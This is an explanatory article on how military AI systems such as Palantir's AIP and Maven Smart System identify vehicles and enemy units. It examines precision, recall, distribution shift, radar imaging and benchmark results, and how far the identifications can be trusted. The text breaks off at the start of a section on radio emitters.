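# How military AI systems identify enemy units from their equipment, and how far the identification can be trusted

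## What the machine is asked to infer

Unit identification is the judgement that a group of vehicles, radars and radios belongs to a military unit of a certain type and size. Intelligence analysts have long made this judgement by hand, using photographs, intercepted signals and reference books. Armed forces now also use decision-support systems for parts of the work. This software gathers and interprets information and suggests conclusions or actions, while a person decides. That person, the operator, is the analyst or officer who reads the suggestion and acts on it or passes it on.

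A widely reported example is a video of 25 April 2023 in which Palantir, an American data-analytics company, introduced AIP, its Artificial Intelligence Platform (Straight Arrow News, *New AI platform can create military battle plans using classified networks*). AIP connects large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to an organisation's private data. In the video's scenario, an operator watching eastern Europe is alerted that military equipment is massing in a field 30 km from friendly forces (AI News, 2023). The operator asks for more detail and then asks what enemy units are in the region. The narrator says that the operator will "leverage AI to build out a likely unit formation" (Vice, *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars*).

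Wired covered Palantir's demonstrations again in March 2026, and NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* retells its account. In that account, the alert comes from radar or satellite imagery, and the chatbot answers that the unit could be an armoured battalion, based on patterns in the equipment. The operator then sends an MQ-9 Reaper drone for better pictures, and the drone finds a T-80, a Soviet-designed tank. Three options for attacking it go up the chain of command: an F-16, long-range artillery, or soldiers with Javelin missiles.

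The video showed an illustrative scenario for capabilities that Palantir was still planning, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The video gave no accuracy figure for the answer about the unit. Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war* noted that Palantir did not explain how it would keep the language models from inventing facts. Those models were small even for the time. *Battlefield Chat*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists three, with 3, 12 and 20 billion parameters, alongside an object-detection model that Palantir did not specify. The video is therefore poor evidence of what current software can or cannot do.

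The drone confirmed that there was a tank, and the rest of the scenario is about attacking it. Nothing in the scenario tests whether the tank belonged to an armoured battalion. AI News reported that AIP's answers link to the underlying data records, so an operator could check which images the suggestion was based on, but those images would not show how the software inferred a battalion from tanks.

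### Units, and why analysts infer them

A unit's echelon is its level in the army's hierarchy: platoon, company, battalion, regiment or brigade, division. Unit sizes are fairly regular on paper. On the Soviet pattern, three tanks make a platoon, three platoons and the commander's tank make a company of ten, and three companies and another commander's tank make a battalion of thirty-one. An American tank company has fourteen tanks. Intelligence staffs record such facts about each foreign army in an order of battle, which lists the army's units with their structure, equipment, strength and location.

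A signature is the measurable trace by which an analyst or a program recognises equipment, such as its outline, heat, radar image or radio signal. A template is a stored description of what a type of unit should contain and how it usually lays itself out on the ground. For instance, a template for a tank battalion on the move would have the tanks in company columns, with a command post, recovery vehicles, fuel trucks and perhaps some air defence at set distances.

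Analysts want to identify the unit because they can infer more from it than from a list of vehicles. If the ten tanks in a wood are a company, the rest of a battalion is probably around them, with twenty-one more tanks to look for. Analysts also know how far a battalion can go before it needs fuel, how wide a front it can attack on, and whether it can cross a river without help. Its position is also evidence of what the enemy intends. A tank battalion close behind the front line with bridging equipment looks like it is preparing to attack, while the same battalion far to the rear may be in reserve or under repair.

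These benefits carry a risk, because the unit's name leads an analyst to believe in equipment that nobody has observed. Ten tanks in a single picture could be a full company, a third of a battalion with the rest under trees, or all that a battalion has left after a month of fighting, and the picture may look the same in each case. Identifying them as part of a full battalion tells the analyst about twenty-one more tanks if that is correct, but if it is wrong, the analyst believes in twenty-one tanks that don't exist.

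### From a detection to a decision

People often confuse three questions: whether there is a vehicle, what type it is, and what unit it belongs to. An analyst can check the first against the image, and usually the second against a sharper image of the kind the Reaper supplied. An image alone cannot settle the third, because a vehicle's unit depends on who commands it, who fuels it and whose radio net it is on. Confirmation tends to come from other evidence, such as intercepted messages, captured documents, prisoners or markings. To go further and identify the particular battalion, an analyst needs the order of battle as well as a template.

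A good score on one question is therefore weak evidence of a good score on the next. Software that finds 95 of every 100 vehicles may still confuse tanks with other tracked vehicles. Even if it names every vehicle correctly, it may assign them to the wrong unit.

The path from sensor to suggestion has six steps:

1. Detect. A model marks the places in an image, or the stretches of a radio recording, where there may be something of military interest.
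2. Classify. The same model or another one gives each detection a type: tank, truck, air-defence radar.
3. Group. Software or an analyst sorts the detections into sets that seem to belong together, by distance, movement and time.
4. Match. The software or the analyst compares each set with the templates and picks the type of unit that fits best.
5. State in words. A language model, or a fixed form, turns the match into a sentence such as "likely an armoured battalion".
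6. Decide. The operator accepts the suggestion, rejects it, or asks for another look.

Palantir's video shows a detection, then a sentence from the chatbot, then a decision. Press accounts of the video do not describe the grouping or the matching, so it is unclear whether a separate program did that work and the chatbot reported the result, or whether the language model named the unit directly from a list of equipment. The difference matters because an engineer can test a matching program on its own, but a language model that does everything in one step leaves no intermediate result to check.

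### Maven Smart System

The best-documented system in use is Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to label drone imagery with AI. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. CSIS uses "Maven" for the whole programme, including the models that recognise targets, and "Maven Smart System" for the software platform in which operators work with the results.

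The platform combines drone video, signals intelligence, documents, ground radar and synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from many echoes and works at night and through cloud. By 2024 the US command for the Middle East had connected 179 data sources to the platform, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on the project CSIS cites. Computer-vision models search the satellite and drone pictures and put a yellow box around each potential target, and analysts are responsible for checking the labels. This work covers detection and classification, two of the six steps.

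Maven adds a language-model layer to this, again using AIP. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections, find patterns in them over time, and help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, detections from an outside AI system flowed into Maven, where operators could query them in ordinary language. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, the BBC's sources described a similar process in which imagery data went on to language models, which helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. This comes close to the exchange in the 2023 video, but none of these accounts describes Maven naming an enemy battalion, and it would be a mistake to treat the video as a recording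 of the fielded system.

The Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS, and more than 100,000 in September 2026, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps opened access to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). NATO bought the system for its military headquarters in Europe in 2025 and declared it fully ready in June 2026, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO*.

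The published claims for Maven are mostly about speed. It helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, CSIS writes, and in exercises in 2023 and 2024 a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Neither figure measures how often identifications were correct. Maven's accuracy has been measured on single vehicles, and those results are covered in the discussion of image recognition. Palantir says that people select and approve the targets, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, but how much they relied on the software is in dispute after the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

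The supplier of Maven's language model changed during 2026, but accounts differ on when. Palantir makes no AI models itself, its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in an interview (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). Until this year Maven relied on Claude, from the AI company Anthropic. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that its users had ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). But the BBC's sources said that Claude was still in use, embedded in Maven, in the week before the Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's tools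 (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

By mid-October, both the Pentagon and Palantir had said the replacement of Anthropic's AI was complete. Palantir's Shyam Sankar said, "It's already been replaced" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He named xAI, OpenAI and Google as suppliers, along with models that users can host themselves, such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Clubic, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

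A test of how well a model identifies units applies only to that model. Some of Maven's prompts and workflows were built with Claude, and a source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software, as CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported in March. Anything learned about the old system's mistakes would have to be checked again on the new one.

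### How to count the mistakes

Engineers usually score a detector on precision, the share of its detections that are right, and recall, the share of the real objects that it finds. A detector can trade one for the other. If it marks every dark patch as a tank, it will miss few tanks, but most of its detections will be shadows.

A confusion matrix shows which things the detector confuses with which, information that neither number gives. It is a table of how often the detector gives each possible label to each true type. Here is an invented one for a force of 50 tanks, 100 infantry fighting vehicles (tracked carriers with a turret and a gun, easy to mistake for tanks) and 200 trucks.

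| True type | Labelled tank | Labelled fighting vehicle | Labelled truck | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank (50) | 40 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Fighting vehicle (100) | 15 | 75 | 4 | 6 |
| Truck (200) | 5 | 9 | 170 | 16 |

The detector found and correctly labelled 40 of the 50 tanks, so its recall for tanks is 80%. It used the label "tank" 60 times and was right 40 times, so its precision is 67%. (A fuller table would have a row for labels on empty ground, which lower precision further.)

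The pattern of the errors matters more than their number when identifying a unit. The real force has one tank for every two fighting vehicles, but the labels show 60 tanks and 90 fighting vehicles, or two tanks for every three fighting vehicles. The errors therefore make a mechanised infantry force look more like an armoured one.

Precision also depends on the mix of vehicles in front of the sensor. If the number of fighting vehicles and trucks doubles while the tanks and the detector are unchanged, recall stays at 80% but precision drops to 50%, because there are twice as many vehicles to mistake for a tank. A precision figure from one test therefore doesn't carry over to a battlefield with a different mix.

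The same dependence on what was there to begin with holds for units, and Bayes' rule gives it an exact form. In odds, the rule reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable one hypothesis is against another before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. Suppose an analyst thinks that the unit in the field is either an armoured battalion or a mechanised infantry battalion with some tanks attached, with odds of 1 to 4 on the armoured one, and that the observed pattern of equipment is six times more probable from an armoured battalion:

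1/4 × 6 = 6/4, or a probability of 60%

Although the evidence was fairly strong, the identification is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, because armoured battalions were less common to begin with.

The drone's picture of a T-80 adds little, because both kinds of battalion have tanks and the drone would be almost equally likely to see one in either case. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the probability stays at about 60%. If the alternative were a supply column with no tanks, the same picture would have changed the probability a great deal.

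The 6 is the least reliable number in the calculation. To know it, an analyst would need a record of how often each kind of battalion shows that pattern of equipment in the field during wartime. The labelled vehicle images that engineers use to test detectors do not contain that information.

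## Recognising vehicles in radar images, satellite photographs and drone video

Researchers can use labelled vehicle images to measure how often a program finds a vehicle and gives it the right type, which is a narrower problem than working out which battalion is in the field. They have worked on this for three decades, mostly with radar images of single vehicles. The best programs now score above 95% when the test images resemble the training images, but often below 40% when the viewing angle or the surroundings change. Engineers call a difference between training conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift.

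### How a radar image forms

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) computes its picture from many echoes, whereas a camera collects its light in an instant. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a large set of vehicle images from a radar on a drone, and gives settings that can be used to work through the process in numbers.

1. Time the echoes. The radar looks sideways and down, and sends out a pulse. Echoes from farther away return later, so the delay gives the distance. How close together two objects can be before their echoes merge depends on the pulse's bandwidth, the range of frequencies in it. The limit is the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth. For this radar, with a bandwidth of 1,200 MHz, that is 12.5 cm.
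2. Move and repeat. A single pulse gives distance but not position along the flight path, because the beam covers a wide strip and everything at the same distance answers at the same moment. The drone flew at 10 metres a second and sent about 125 pulses a second, so it took a new set of echoes every 8 cm.
3. Combine the echoes. As the drone passes a point on the ground, the distance to that point shrinks and then grows, and the phase of the echo (where the wave is in its cycle) changes with it. Each point has its own pattern of change. For every point in turn, a computer adds up the echoes according to the pattern expected there. Echoes from that point reinforce each other and the others largely cancel out.
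4. Correct for the flight. The radar's waves are about 3 cm long, and a drone in the wind strays by more than that. Satellite navigation and motion sensors record where it really was, and software adjusts the echoes.
5. Project onto the ground. The computed image shows distances along the slanting line of sight. Software stretches it to match a map and reduces the brightness to 256 levels.

The third step gives the technique its name, because the result is as sharp as if the drone had carried an antenna (an aperture) as long as the section of its path used for the image. The size of the smallest detail the radar can resolve along the path is roughly the wavelength divided by twice the angle, in radians, through which its view of the point turns. To resolve 15 cm with a 3 cm wave, the view has to turn by about 6 degrees. For a vehicle 600 m away, the drone has to fly about 60 m and send more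 than 700 pulses.

### Why a vehicle looks like a handful of dots

Smooth metal reflects radar waves as a mirror reflects light, so most panels of a vehicle reflect them away from the radar and look dark. The few places that reflect them straight back look bright, such as a corner where plates meet, the angle between the hull and the ground, or a panel facing the radar. In *SAR-GTR*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat the whole echo as the sum of the reflections from these places, called scattering centres, and describe each centre with seven numbers, including its strength and position.

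A tank in a radar image is a loose cluster of bright dots with a dark patch behind it. If the tank turns by a few degrees, some corners stop facing the radar and others start to, so some dots disappear and new ones appear elsewhere. Xiong and colleagues point out that even the number of scattering centres, the points on the vehicle that produce the dots, differs between views of the same type of vehicle. A program that compares images may find less in common between the front and the side of one tank than between the fronts of two different tanks.

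The depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down, also affects the length of the vehicle's shadow, the dark patch where the vehicle blocks the beam from reaching the ground. A vehicle 2.4 m high casts a shadow 9 m long at a depression angle of 15 degrees, but only 1.4 m at 60 degrees. Tall objects also lean towards the radar in the image, because their tops are nearer to it than their bases. This effect, called layover, can put the echo of a tree on top of a vehicle parked in front of it.

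### From an image chip to a label

After detection, software cuts a small square, called a chip, out of the image around each marked place. In the dataset that Liu and colleagues built, each chip is 128 by 128 pixels and contains one vehicle.

The chip goes into a neural network. The early layers of the network respond to small patterns, such as a bright dot or an edge, and later layers respond to arrangements of these patterns. The last layer produces one number for each type of vehicle on a fixed list. A standard formula, the softmax, turns those numbers into shares:

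share of type i = e^(score i) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all types

If the scores are 4 for a tank, 2 for an infantry fighting vehicle and 1 for a truck, the shares are 84%, 11% and 4%, and the network labels the vehicle a tank. The 84% can be read as the probability that the vehicle is a tank only if somebody has checked the network's calibration.

A classifier whose categories are tank, fighting vehicle and truck divides 100% among those three whatever is in the picture, even if it is a combine harvester. The basic design cannot reject every category, but engineers can add an "unknown" category or withhold any label whose share falls below a threshold.

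Training shows the network labelled image chips and adjusts its internal weights until the correct vehicle type gets the highest score. This procedure doesn't require the network to use the vehicle itself, so if every picture of one truck has the same patch of gravel in the corner, the network can learn to identify the truck by the gravel.

### Photographs and drone video

Networks for satellite photographs and drone video work in much the same way, but on images a person can read. An analyst who doubts the label "tank" on a sharp photograph can look for the turret and the gun. The camera needs a clear view and either daylight or, at night, a heat sensor.

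How much anyone can tell from a photograph depends on how many pixels the vehicle covers. A common rule of thumb goes back to tests that John Johnson ran for the US Army in the 1950s. To detect a target half the time, his observers needed to resolve about one pair of light and dark lines across its narrow side. They needed about four pairs to recognise what class of vehicle it was, and between six and seven to identify the model. A pair of lines takes at least two pixels. For a tank 3.5 m wide, the rule gives these limits:

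| Task | Largest useful pixel |
|---|---|
| Detect that something is there | about 1.75 m |
| Tell a tank from a truck | about 45 cm |
| Name the model | about 27 cm |

These limits are for people looking at targets with good contrast, and they require a correct answer only half the time. A network may do better or worse. The rule also doesn't apply neatly to radar, where a vehicle appears as a set of dots with no outline to trace. Liu and colleagues write that the large public sets of satellite radar images have a resolution coarser than 1 m, which makes small targets such as vehicles hard to detect and classify in complex scenes. The two vehicle sets most used for testing come from aircraft and have a resolution of 30 cm or better.

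Project Maven's first algorithms examined each frame of drone video separately, Katrina Manson said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. An object might be detected in one frame and missed in the next, so the labels flickered on and off. The software also marked far too many things, and the analysts soon stopped using it. When it marked a person with a solid blob, the blob could hide a weapon on his shoulder, while an outlined box left the weapon visible.

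A tracker that carries each detection over to the next frame removes the flicker but adds little evidence about what the vehicle is. If a tree hides half of the tank, it hides the same half in all thirty frames of that second, so thirty matching labels are only slightly better evidence than one until the drone or the tank has moved.

### MSTAR, the grass field

For more than 25 years, the main test for recognising vehicles in radar images was MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a dataset that two American defence research bodies, the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, released in the 1990s. It contains images of ten types of vehicle, most of them Soviet designs, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and the ZIL-131 truck. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and then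 identifies the vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees. Networks now identify about 99% of them correctly.

That score is now only of historical interest, because the two angles are almost the same, the vehicle is always in the middle of the chip, and most of the public images come from a single grassy site. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR. This reflects the shortage of public data more than the quality of the test.

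In 2004 and 2005, Schumacher and two co-authors showed that several methods for recognising vehicles in radar images scored well because the training and test images shared the same ground, according to Shaya (2026), *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* Belloni and colleagues later took a trained network that scored 98% and removed the ground from the images, which reduced its score to 33%. When they hid the vehicle and left the ground, the network scored 27%, so it relied on the ground almost as much as on the vehicle.

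### ATRNet-STAR, with new angles and new scenes

The drone radar dataset ATRNet-STAR was an attempt to replace MSTAR. Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology placed 40 types of civilian cars, buses, trucks and special vehicles in five kinds of scene: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The drone flew around them at four depression angles. The published total of 194,324 images includes each picture twice, once along the line of sight and once projected onto the ground. Shaya counts 97,375 separate image chips in the ground version.

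The tests train a network under one set of conditions and try it under another. These are the best results among ten networks, where pure guessing would give 2.5%:

| What changes | Trained on | Tested on | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a random 70% of the images | the other 30% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | X band | Ku band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (the direction in which the wave oscillates) | one setting | the other settings | 84.6% |
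| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% |
| Scene | sandstone and bare soil | city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Side of the vehicle in view | a 60° sector | the other 300° | 29.0% |

The score falls relatively little when the radar's settings change, but by more than half when the geometry or surroundings change. In the depression-angle test, the best network scored 63% at 30 degrees, 45% at 45 degrees and 21% at 60 degrees, so the loss grows as the angle moves further from the one used in training. The researchers write that they have found no good method for dealing with changes of scene or angle.

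SARATR-X scored highest on the standard test but only 19.5% on new scenes. It is a foundation model, a large network that first trains on a broad collection of images (here about 180,000 radar images) and then adapts to a specific task. HDANet, the best network on new scenes, came fifth in the standard test with 89.1%. A military buyer who relied on the standard test score would therefore have picked the wrong network for use in unfamiliar terrain.

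Accuracy was lower in woodland, where armies often hide, than in any other scene. HDANet scored 27.6% there and SARATR-X scored 2.7%, the latter being about the same as guessing.

Performance fell similarly when systems had to find the vehicle in a larger image and name it. The best mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over a range of thresholds, was 95.5% under standard conditions and 37.2% after the change of scene.

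Even the 96.4% probably overstates how well the networks perform. The standard test splits the images at random into training and test sets, and Shaya notes that pictures of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. Many test images therefore have a near-duplicate in the training set.

### How much of the score is the vehicle?

Shaya set out to measure how much of these scores comes from the ground around the vehicle. The study is a single-author preprint, but its code is public and each result is the average of three training runs. Its main network was ConvNeXt, a modern design that first trained on ordinary photographs. Shaya gave it several versions of the same chips, always training and testing on the same version:

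| What the network sees | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole chip | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only, with a square around the vehicle blanked out | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only, with everything outside the square blanked out | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| The position of the blank square and no image at all | 5.2% | 5.2% |

(The 90.8% is lower than the scores of Liu and colleagues because Shaya used fewer training images.)

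The background-only result shows that, in familiar scenes, a network can identify the type of vehicle from the ground alone nearly two thirds of the time. The effect is stronger on MSTAR. With the vehicle removed and only a thin frame of ground left at the edge of the chip, the network scored 73.3%, against 10% for guessing.

This result alone doesn't prove that a network given the whole chip uses the ground. The vehicle-only network scored 87.3%, so a network could in principle have relied on the vehicle instead. But in the new scenes, blanking out the background raised the score from 22.8% to 30.8%. Removing the background would not have helped if the network had ignored it, so the network must have learned to use it, and in a new place it pointed to the wrong answers.

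The vehicles are not always in the centre of the chip, so the position of the blank square could have revealed their type. The last row of the table is a check for this, and it shows that the position revealed very little.

Some of the "background" score may come from the vehicle's shadow. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a truck 3 m high casts a shadow about 11 m long. The blanked square is roughly 10 to 12 m wide, if a pixel is about as large as the stated resolution, so the end of the shadow may stick out. The effect is probably small, because a shadow's shape should carry over at least partly from one scene to another, but the background-only score in new scenes is barely better than the score for the position of the square.

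Cutting out the background helped, but the 8 points were only a small part of the loss. The vehicle-only network still scored 94.7% on held-out images from its training scenes and 30.8% in new ones. Part of the remaining loss may come from ground inside the square. The square is 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle's box is 45, so about two thirds of the "vehicle" image is surroundings. The rest of the loss must come from how the new places change the vehicle's own echo, through shadows from buildings and layover from trees.

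More training on radar images did not help either. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 points higher than ConvNeXt in familiar scenes, so it relied more on the ground. The ordinary score did not reveal this, because the two were about equal on whole chips. Shaya suggests that SARATR-X's first round of training, filling in hidden parts of radar images, makes a network good at modelling terrain, but has not tested the idea.

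### Gaps in the reference library

In another experiment, Shaya varied the depression angles in the training set and kept the number of images fixed at 230 per type, so that adding an angle never added data. The accuracy depended mostly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle:

| Gap to the nearest training angle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15° | 57% |
| 30° | 39% |
| 45° | 26% |

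Training on more angles did not help. A network trained only on images taken at 30 degrees correctly identified 71.0% of the vehicles at 45 degrees. With images from 60 degrees mixed in, so that the test angle was between two training angles, it identified 71.3%. With images from 15 degrees mixed in instead, accuracy fell to 63.9% because they replaced more useful images. Shaya notes that the extra angles might have helped if the total number of training images had been larger.

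A military library of reference images would normally cover some vehicles well and others poorly. An army can photograph its own trucks from every side, but it may have only a few pictures of a new enemy air-defence vehicle, all from the same satellite pass. Shaya imitated this by including images at the test angle for 30 of the 40 vehicle types and none at that angle for the other 10.

The network then identified the ten missing types less accurately than when no type had images at that angle. With a gap of 45 degrees, its accuracy on them fell from 22.4% to 9.0%. It labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 well-covered types, compared with about 75% if its errors had been random. According to Shaya, the network uses the way vehicles look from the steep angle as a clue to their type. Its training images from that angle show only the 30 types, so it tends to label any image from that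 angle as one of them. Accuracy on those 30 types was 69%, so the system would have seemed to be working tolerably well.

This error is a problem for an operator because the system labels a rare vehicle as a common one, and the rare vehicle is often the informative one. Shaya calls these identifications confident, but the published results don't show that, because they record only which label scored highest and omit the score.

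Shaya proposes a remedy that does not require a better network. The system has on record the angle of every image it takes and of every reference image it holds. For each candidate type, it can compute the gap between the new image's angle and those of the reference images, and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

### What civilian vehicles cannot show

All 40 vehicle types in ATRNet-STAR are civilian. A tank has tracks, a turret and gun barrel that turn together, hatches that may be open or shut, and often boxes, fuel drums or extra armour bolted on by the crew. Each of these can add or remove scattering centres, so two tanks of the same model may look less alike in a radar image than two vans from the same factory. Armies also build very different weapons on a common hull, so an air-defence vehicle and a troop carrier may share most of their shape.

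Some of these differences make the military task easier. Telling a tank from a fuel truck should be easier than telling one small car from another, as ATRNet-STAR requires. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to accuracy on tanks, which could be higher or lower. The sensitivity to angle and surroundings should still apply, because it comes from the physics of the radar and the way networks learn, and because networks trained on MSTAR, which contains real military vehicles, are also sensitive to backgrounds.

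The collection conditions were also easier than those on a battlefield. The drone flew mostly in light winds and dry weather. The team kept the vehicles a set distance apart, left out dense groups such as full car parks, and could not label some vehicles because they were too heavily hidden. A company of tanks under trees is close together and hidden, and camouflage would hide it further.

### Maven's figures from the field

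The published figures for Maven are older and much less well documented than the laboratory tests.

Project Maven's team fielded its first algorithms at the end of 2017. A week into combat trials in the Middle East, Defense One reported that they were about 80% accurate at identifying people, vehicles and types of building in video from small ScanEagle drones, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In Somalia, however, special-operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on the project. They later started using it again with a contractor's help. During one live raid it detected a person in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

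The most quoted figures come from tests reported in 2024. York (2024), citing Bloomberg in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT*, writes that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, from DeepLearning.AI, gives the same 60% and 84% from the same Bloomberg reporting, but for "objects", not tanks. It adds that Maven's training data was skewed towards deserts and that its success rate dropped elsewhere.

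Neither account gives the number of images, the kind of sensor, or the amount of snow, so the 30% is best read as a sign that snow made recognition much worse, not as a rate to use in planning. According to Manson, the cause was that the models had not been adapted "to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks" when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 (Bateman and Manson, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, podcast, 2026). Her explanation makes the drop more believable, but it isn't independent confirmation, because she reports for Bloomberg.

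In 2022 the American targeting cell dealt with the problem by retraining. It collected more satellite images and pressed its suppliers for better algorithms overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv as training material. The resulting model had learned to recognise tanks in a line on a winter road, so the same tanks dispersed in a summer wood would have been another distribution shift.

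*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a similar experience the US Air Force had with a different program. The training data came from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, and the test data came from another sensor viewing several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time, while its own confidence was 90%. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can say which change caused the errors, though Shaya's results suggest that a change of angle would greatly reduce accuracy.

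All of these figures describe outdated models, so they are poor evidence of how well Maven performs today. Algorithms trained in one environment still fail in another, as GZERO Media (2026) noted in May 2026 when introducing an interview with Manson. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, calls military AI a "narrow, faulty tool" whose limits the armed forces are still discovering.

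### What a single accuracy figure hides

The 80% from the Middle East and the "more than half wrong" from Somalia could both be true of the same model. Suppose there are 100 vehicles in the area and the software finds 80 of them, so its recall is 80%. If it also marks 100 rocks, sheds and shadows as vehicles, 100 of its 180 detections are wrong, and its precision is 44%. It is unknown whether this explains the two reports, because neither specifies what was counted.

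The threshold alone can produce such a spread. Here is an invented detector in an area with 100 tanks, at three settings:

| Lowest score that produces a label | Tanks found | False "tank" labels | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | 110 | 90% | 45% |
| 60% | 75 | 25 | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 50 | 3 | 50% | 94% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise the figures in any of these rows. A commander who fears missing an attack would choose the top row, while one about to fire a missile would want the bottom row or better. Without a threshold, "about 60%" could describe a system that misses many tanks or one that often reports tanks that aren't there.

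The task matters as much. A system that "identifies a tank" might detect that something is there, distinguish a tank from a truck, or name the tank's model, and these tasks need very different amounts of detail. The "objects" a system identifies might include buildings, which are large and stand still.

Precision also depends on the mix of objects. Accuracy, the share of all objects labelled correctly, can mislead even more. In a convoy of 90 trucks and 10 tanks, a program that called everything a truck would be 90% accurate but would never find a tank. ATRNet-STAR avoids this problem by including similar numbers of each type, but the vehicles on a real road are not balanced in this way.

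In the same reported tests, Maven's score fell from 60% to 30% in snow, so an average over clear and snowy days would depend mainly on how many of each the test included. It isn't known how long the soldiers who scored 84% had to look at each image, or whether a second look would have helped Maven as much as it would have helped them.

### NGA's claims and its accreditation scheme

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, has been responsible for Maven's image recognition since January 2023. Its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among Maven's successes for military commands an improvement in the models' accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". The wording leaves unclear whether the models have reached that level, and the page gives no accuracy figure for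 the models or for people. If the human standard were the 84% in the 2024 report, a model could meet it and still get about one tank in six wrong.

The agency's other published numbers mostly measure volume and speed rather than accuracy. An NGA official told Manson that computer vision raised the number of US targets from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models have since raised it to 5,000. In a speech in May 2025, the agency's director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that nothing in targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. But he said the best measure of the year was how quickly the models reach a conclusion, and reported that their delay had improved by 80% (Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*).

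In 2024 NGA launched a pilot scheme to check the quality of AI models, called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. Whitworth told reporters at the time that it was needed because positive identification determines whether the government is correct or may have to make "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation", according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*.

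Accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures" (NGA, 2024). This is useful because a careful examiner would ask about backgrounds, angles and random splits of the data. But an operator can't tell from a pass how often the model confuses a tank with an infantry fighting vehicle, and NGA's announcement gives no minimum score.

By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one for Maven and one from another part of the intelligence community. A year later it asked industry for computer-vision models in a campaign that ran until 21 July 2026. Its deputy director, Brett Markham, said that NGA "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build the most advanced models from scratch, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). More models will therefore come from companies, and the agency will depend more on its ability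 to test them.

Whitworth's speech also described GAMBLER, a system that troops have taken on exercises and that can train a new model in the field in hours or days instead of months. This is a sensible response to distribution shift, and similar to what the targeting cell did for Ukraine. However, tests of the earlier model don't cover the new one. Training on recent images may teach it to recognise the local vehicles or only the local ground, and the troops would need new images from somewhere else to find out which.

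## Identifying radars and radios from their signals

A vehicle hidden from cameras by trees can still be detected by the signals it transmits. Any device that transmits radio signals, such as a radar or a radio set, is an emitter. A passive receiver, which only listens, can often detect a radar from beyond the radar's own detection range, because the signal has to travel only one way. Identifying an emitter's type and recognising one particular device are separate tasks, and researchers have measured performance on both mostly in simulation or in the laboratory.

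### What the receiver measures

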